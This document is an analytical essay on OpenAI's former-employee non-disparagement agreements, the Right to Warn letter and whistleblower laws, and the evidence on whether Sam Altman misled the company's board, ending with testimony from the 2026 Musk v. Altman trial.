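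Beth Barnes signed the agreement when she left OpenAI, and later became head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In a comment on the post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she could not recall the risk of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her selling it, and she had assumed that the non-disparagement clause could not possibly cover true and reasonable criticism. She thought signing had probably had some effect on her, but mostly because she wanted AI companies to trust her to keep her promises.

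Barnes nevertheless thought that many researchers, including herself, had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She named three stronger pressures:

- Confidentiality agreements already prohibited criticism based on what people had seen inside a company.
- Companies had informal ways to punish critics, from losing interest in joint research to making life harder for their colleagues.
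- Researchers wanted people to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Barnes's experience may not be typical, because she had sold all her equity in 2023 and had less to lose than people who still held theirs. Piper found that many of the former employees she interviewed were afraid of Altman himself, which fits Barnes's point about informal power. If Barnes is right, the non-disparagement clause mattered less than Mowshowitz supposed. The broader inference still holds, because outsiders cannot read much into silence when other pressures produce it, and those pressures remained after OpenAI dropped the clause.

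The same post also raised a concern about former employees in public roles, including Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and Jade Leung at its British counterpart. If they had promised not to criticise OpenAI, the public could not fully trust their judgments of it. Hilton replied that such jobs rarely call for disparaging a company and that some people may not have noticed the clause when they signed, but he still thought the agreements were highly inappropriate. Nobody showed that an agreement had affected an official decision, but an official who had signed one could not have disclosed the conflict of interest.

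### What OpenAI undid

In *Exodus*, Mowshowitz listed what OpenAI had to do as a first step. Within days, the company had met some of his demands.

| What Mowshowitz asked for | What OpenAI did in May 2024 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A standard release of claims in place of the old document, including for people who had already left | Removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers | It sent notices to former staff instead of signing new agreements with them |
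| The return of Kokotajlo's vested equity | Promised never to cancel vested equity | Little, since Lessig reported that he had it back |
| Release of all current and former staff from non-disparagement | Released former staff unless the promise was mutual | Mutual agreements remained in force |
| Freedom to acknowledge the agreements | Gave permission to at least one person who asked | Some notices did not mention the secrecy clause |
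| A written promise that everyone could sell in all future tender offers | Said it did not expect its practice to change | It kept its discretion over who could sell |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. The wording of the notices varied, and William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, quoted one version in which OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Mowshowitz found this much weaker than a release, since a company can change its intentions. Barnes was released from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, but pointed out that the original agreement required both sides to sign any changes. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was free to criticise the company but still had to hide that he had ever promised not to, so he wrote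 to its human resources department for permission to mention the promise.

When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release, and the post suggested that OpenAI had left out many others. Piper had better evidence. About half a dozen former employees she had already interviewed told her that OpenAI had since released them, and many others confirmed this. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a notice. Those who had signed earlier did not reliably receive one, but could get a release by asking. Piper had exposed the contracts and had no reason to make OpenAI's remedy look better than it was, so her finding largely answers the suspicion that the release was selective. However, the exception for mutual agreements affected important witnesses, since Piper said it covered Sutskever and probably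 Anthropic's leaders.

In June OpenAI changed its rules on tender offers. CNBC had seen documents showing that in at least two earlier sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI now gave both groups the same limit and let former employees who worked for competitors take part. It also promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. The new document did not mention "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees give equity to charity and gain a tax benefit.

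These changes removed much of the leverage that Mowshowitz had described, although former employees still depended on OpenAI for a chance to sell their equity. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was worried about his vested but locked-up equity, a "huge proportion of my net worth", but he did not say that this kept him from criticising OpenAI. OpenAI also published a policy later in 2024 on how staff could raise concerns internally and with government agencies.

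### How unusual the agreements were

The employment lawyer Christine Shen (2024) wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that separation agreements had for years included, as standard, a promise not to criticise the company. Usually the company offers severance pay in return, and an employee who refuses loses only that extra money. OpenAI instead offered departing employees their vested equity, which they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, one of four employment law experts whom Piper consulted for Vox, called a threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

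Piper found similar behaviour at only one other major company, TikTok, and noted that Skype had once faced criticism over something comparable. She reported that the other leading AI companies had no similar policies. Mowshowitz acknowledged that such comparisons are difficult because agreements of this kind are designed to stay hidden.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and never reveal them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and now regretted doing so routinely. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement could say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been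 "unclear on this point".

Habryka replied to McCandlish that the statement was, as far as he could tell, a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew about had been perfectly clear and had expressly forbidden people to mention the clause. McCandlish then explained that he meant everyone was now free to discuss the agreements, not that Anthropic had never offered confidential ones. Piper's comparison therefore holds for the threat to vested equity, the most coercive part of OpenAI's practice, but not for the secrecy. Silence from people who had accepted Anthropic's severance terms was also a poor guide to what they thought.

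### The Right to Warn letter and whistleblower law

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter wanted rules for the whole industry. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks from advanced AI were not yet regulated. Mowshowitz reproduced the letter, which asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
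2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in general but thought the fourth principle would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. He said that company leaders had long allowed employees to talk publicly about the dangers of AGI, as long as they did not share confidential information. He argued that if safety staff reserved the right to break that rule, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues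 had included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay a product, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

Under the letter's conditions, employees should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed, and avoid revealing more than necessary. Until a company created that process, its staff would be free to take their concerns to the public. Achiam's description was therefore too broad for a company that had adopted the second principle, but closer to the truth for one that had not. Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, defended the freedom to go public as a way to make companies build a process that people would use.

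Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he doubted companies would really adopt a culture of open criticism. He opposed the fourth as written because he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage and did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate. He thought it reasonable, however, to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who sounded the alarm. In an extreme case, he wanted employees to break the rules and accept the consequences, which he called a duty to warn rather than a right. He also wanted a government body that could receive confidential warnings.

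In *Exodus*, Mowshowitz pointed to the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. A year later the governor signed SB 53, which bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not give those employees a right to disclose confidential information to the public.

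## Whether Altman's apology and the board's defence were credible

On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article appeared, Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been in any document. He wrote "this is on me" and "I did not know this was happening and I should have." He added that his team had been fixing the papers for "the past month or so" and that any worried former employee could contact him.

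Mowshowitz thanked Altman for acknowledging the problem and promising to fix it, but said this was not enough until OpenAI had actually done so. He dismissed the claim of ignorance as "Bullshit".

### The equity and the repairs

No former employee is known to have lost vested units for refusing to sign, so Altman's first claim has held up. Mowshowitz did not dispute it, since the threat alone had worked. But he noticed that Altman gave up a possible defence by writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Altman thereby conceded that he thought of the units as pay people had already earned. A lawyer could otherwise have argued that profit participation units were shares in a partnership, which a person might fairly lose on leaving.

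It was unclear whether OpenAI's promise not to take equity from people who refused to sign was a change in policy. When Piper asked a company spokesperson about this the night before Altman's statement, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Several former employees told Piper that it would be a big change. If they were right, OpenAI was presenting a new rule as one it had always followed.

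Altman's claim about the repairs is hard to check because OpenAI gave two different dates for discovering the problem. By one account it noticed in February 2024 and began updating the papers in April. But Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the team had caught it "~month ago", which would mean April. Kwon also acknowledged in the message, part of which Hasnain quoted on a personal website, that the provision had existed since 2019.

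Piper found the old terms in exit papers dated as late as 29 April. OpenAI's lawyers may have been drafting new papers while other staff kept using the old ones, in which case Altman's third claim was literally true. Mowshowitz replied that two months was more than enough time to stop the pressure. He was right, since managers could have told staff to stop threatening people's equity before the lawyers finished a new contract.

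### What Altman's signature proves

The second claim, that Altman did not know, matters most for judging his honesty. Four days after his statement, Vox published company documents that several senior executives had signed.

| Document | Who signed it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers, 10 April 2023 | Altman | Terms that let the company claw back equity |
| Separation letter | Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people | A plain statement that leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
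| Exit agreements, as late as 29 April 2024 | Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer | The ban on criticism and the duty to keep the agreement secret |

Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know about the terms. Business Insider said more cautiously that Vox's report questioned his claim that he did not. His signature proves that he formally approved the terms 13 months before he apologised for them, but not that he read them.

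Mowshowitz gave much of the innocent explanation himself. He wrote that running OpenAI is overwhelming, that no chief executive can read every legal document, and that many lawyers think it is their job to make contracts as one-sided as possible. Altman could have signed a thick set of incorporation papers on his lawyers' advice. The word "this" in Altman's apology could also mean either that the clause existed or that his staff were using it to frighten people into silence, and he could have known about the clause without knowing how it was being used.

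Mowshowitz rejected this explanation because the terms were so unusual. He had asked around and concluded that lawyers do not sneak in such terms unless the client knows what kind of lawyers it is hiring. His inquiries were informal, but the employment lawyers Piper consulted also thought the threat to vested equity was unusual. Mowshowitz relayed another argument, that Altman cannot have believed that everybody who left was promising never to criticise OpenAI in return for nothing. This is a good point if Altman knew that they were all signing and that the company was not offering severance pay, but nobody has shown that he knew either of these things.

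One defence of Altman was that he was too shrewd to have knowingly allowed such contracts, because they were bound to come out and cause a scandal. Mowshowitz replied that he had learned to give little weight to arguments that someone is too clever to do something stupid. In any case, by Kwon's account the provision had existed for five years before outsiders learned of it, so betting that it would stay secret was not obviously foolish.

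The executives' signatures make it harder to believe that Altman did not know about the threat, because Kwon, Yoon and Lightcap would all have had to use or approve it without him finding out. The evidence against Kwon is stronger than the evidence against Altman, since the letter Kwon signed stated the threat in a single sentence. Altman probably knew the company had this power over former employees, but it is less clear that he knew how his staff were using it. Mowshowitz was more certain that Altman was lying than the documents justify.

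### Toner's account of the firing

Ten days after Altman's apology, Helen Toner explained on a podcast why the old board had fired him. She said that for years he had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied to them outright. She gave four examples:

- The directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.
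- On multiple occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.
- After Toner published her academic paper, he lied to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board.

Toner said two executives had come to the board in October 2023 with screenshots and other documents. The executives said they could not trust Altman, and spoke of "psychological abuse". The board then discussed the matter for weeks and told almost no one but its lawyers, because the directors expected Altman to fight back as soon as he heard of it.

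Mowshowitz believed most of Toner's account but corrected it in two places. After asking for clarification of her first two examples, he confirmed that Altman had withheld the information, not lied about it. He also thought the failure to announce ChatGPT was less shocking than it sounded, since OpenAI had launched it quietly and nobody there expected it to become so popular. Toner had also said that the start-up investor Y Combinator once fired Altman. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied this, saying that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI and had agreed to choose one. Mowshowitz mostly accepted Graham's version and suggested that "forced to choose" or "effectively fired" would be more accurate.

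The fourth example is the most serious, and it was public before Toner described it. In December 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Altman had divided the directors by lying about who wanted Toner gone, according to a reader's comment under Mowshowitz's first post on the crisis. The newspaper's sources may have included the directors themselves, so its report may not independently confirm Toner's account.

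The other examples have since received some support. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

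On the safety processes, Farrow and Marantz of *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft put an early ChatGPT model into use in India before finishing a mandatory safety check. In passages that Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #16*, they wrote that Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, and that Tasha McCauley found out when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting. This is again a case of withholding information, but about a safety procedure the directors would have had good reason to ask about.

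Mowshowitz criticised how the directors acted on what they knew. They had weeks to prepare a clear public statement and to get the two executives to put their complaints on the record, but they did neither, and they fired Altman while a tender offer was pending. When Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they stood by the decision, he objected that they had been two of the four directors who let Altman come back. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the board had meant well and that Altman's conduct did not justify firing him, but he agreed that directors who take such a step owe everyone affected a convincing explanation.

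### The new board's reply

Bret Taylor, the chairman of the new board, said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed out that over 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. He also cited WilmerHale's finding that worries about product safety did not lead to the firing.

Mowshowitz noticed that Taylor's reply disputed none of Toner's claims, and thought it looked "awfully close to a corroboration". Toner had said that Altman misled the directors, including about safety procedures, not that they fired him because a product was unsafe. Her claim and WilmerHale's finding could both be true.

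Taylor's answer leaves Toner's charges uncontested, which helps her somewhat, but it does not confirm them. His failure to deny them is as hard to interpret as the former employees' silence. He might have declined to answer point by point because the charges were true, because his lawyers had advised him not to, or because a public argument would keep the story in the news. He was also not on the board during most of the events, so he could not have denied those from his own knowledge.

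Taylor and Larry Summers also replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist*, saying they had found Altman forthcoming. They were describing the months after his return, when he had every reason to keep directors informed because the old board had just fired him over a lack of candour. Their experience is weak evidence of how he treated that board.

Both men relied on WilmerHale's review, and in 2026 it turned out that the firm had produced no written report. Farrow and Marantz described oral briefings instead. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received one. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the magazine that doubts about the review might require another investigation.

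Mowshowitz took all this as confirmation that the investigation had been "mostly fake". He read the article as showing that the investigation had looked only for narrow, possibly criminal wrongdoing, so that the board could acquit Altman and get back to business. His suspicion in March 2024 had rested largely on one anonymous source, and the new reporting gives it much better support. But the firm had examined tens of thousands of documents, and a real investigation can end in an oral briefing. The lack of a written report matters most for Taylor's defence, because he was asking the public to trust findings that outsiders could not read.

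### The argument from pattern

Toner said that Altman could explain away any single incident, and that the directors stopped trusting him because there were so many. Mowshowitz agreed, and complained that critics of the old board would pick out the weakest example and judge the whole case by it.

Arguments of this kind can be very strong. Suppose each incident is twice as likely under a chief executive who habitually deceives people as under one who is merely careless. Five independent incidents then favour habitual deception by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. But if all five come from the same aggrieved colleague, together they may be little stronger than a single incident, which favours it by only 2 to 1. They are weaker still if somebody searched years of messages for the worst examples, since such a search would turn up something against almost any executive.

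Some of the evidence against Altman has these same weaknesses. Ilya Sutskever had already reached his conclusion when he gathered evidence for his 52-page memo to the outside directors, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In his sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited because most of the directors were friendly with Altman, which changed when some of them left the board. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, either Adam D'Angelo or all three outside directors had asked him to collect screenshots to support his complaints.

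Sutskever also relied on other people's accounts. In the memo, for example, he wrote that Altman had pitted Mira Murati against Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive. When a lawyer asked who had told him this, Sutskever answered, "Mira." In his post on the deposition, Mowshowitz wrote that Sutskever and Murati had set the firing in motion. Toner also later testified that it began when Sutskever confided in her. The complaints of Sutskever, Murati and the directors therefore overlap, and treating them as separate witnesses would exaggerate the case against Altman.

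Dario Amodei's account is more independent. He left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the firing, and kept his own notes about Altman. *The New Yorker* reported that he and Sutskever had never been close friends but came to similar conclusions. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the magazine's material included memos by both men.

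Amodei said that during negotiations with Microsoft, he discovered a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with other companies. This undid the safety commitment he cared about most, a promise to stop competing and help another project that was close to AGI. Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman told the magazine he did not remember this.

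The reporters also described a 2017 incident unrelated to the quarrels among OpenAI's executives. Altman told American intelligence officials at a meeting that China already had an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" under way. To keep up, he said, OpenAI would need public funding in the billions. He promised one official evidence but never sent it. Altman said he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

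Many of Altman's replies to the magazine were of this kind. He also did not recall telling the directors, in a tense call after they fired him, "I can't change my personality." People forget conversations from years before, and a failure to remember is not a confession, just as Taylor's failure to deny was not, but it also does not contradict the other person's account.

Several of the main accusers also had a motive, since Amodei, Sutskever and Murati had all founded companies that compete with OpenAI. But if Amodei wrote his notes at the time, he did so before he had a rival business to promote. Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither Amodei's nor Sutskever's documents contained a "smoking gun". Mowshowitz thought their article was mostly fair, but that it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and included some details they could have cut. He also thought Altman's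 account of his break with Musk was more accurate than Musk's.

After Sutskever's deposition came out, Achiam defended Altman's character, predicting that history would show him to be "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics, so he was not an automatic defender of the company. Mowshowitz replied that Altman had a severe problem with lying and manipulation even by the standards of his peers, but still thought him a better head of OpenAI than a typical replacement would be.

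The incidents that do not depend on Sutskever or Murati are enough to make the pattern credible, though they don't justify treating every accusation as true. They are also a reason not to accept "I did not know" on Altman's word alone. But Mowshowitz treated the exit papers as part of a "consistent pattern of deception", and if he also uses that pattern to show that Altman lied about the papers, he is partly assuming what he wants to prove. The case that Altman lied about them has to rest on the other incidents alone.

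### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission, and his lawyers made Altman's honesty central to the case. Several people who had criticised Altman in memos or interviews had to answer questions under oath.

Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also described a toxic culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, though the board had heard this from others.

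Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. By his own account, he had changed his mind about what would happen to OpenAI. That does not imply he had decided his charges were false, though his change of side in 2023 had looked like a retraction.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered, "I believe so." Asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Standard's *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* reports that Molo cited eight witnesses who had said Altman misled or lied to people. One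 of the eight was Musk, and others had worked together on the firing, so they were not eight independent sources.

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he himself later acknowledged an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator. Tech Brew reported this, along with a brief in which his lawyers accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". A holding through someone else's fund is not the same as owning shares, and Altman may not have thought of it as equity. Still, he left out a financial interest that his listeners would have wanted to know about, as Toner complained he had done with the startup fund.

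Achiam testified in Altman's favour, saying that in all his direct dealings with Altman, "I feel that he's been honest with me." Devdiscourse's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* quoted him along with OpenAI's lead lawyer, who called the attack on Altman "character assassination". Achiam's testimony is a useful check on the case against Altman, which was built largely on testimony from people who had fallen out with him. But Altman could have been honest with Achiam while misleading the directors.

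After three weeks of testimony, the jury of nine took about two hours to reject Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, exactly two years after the apology. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and did not rule on the merits, as Goldman explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided whether Altman had lied to his directors. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.
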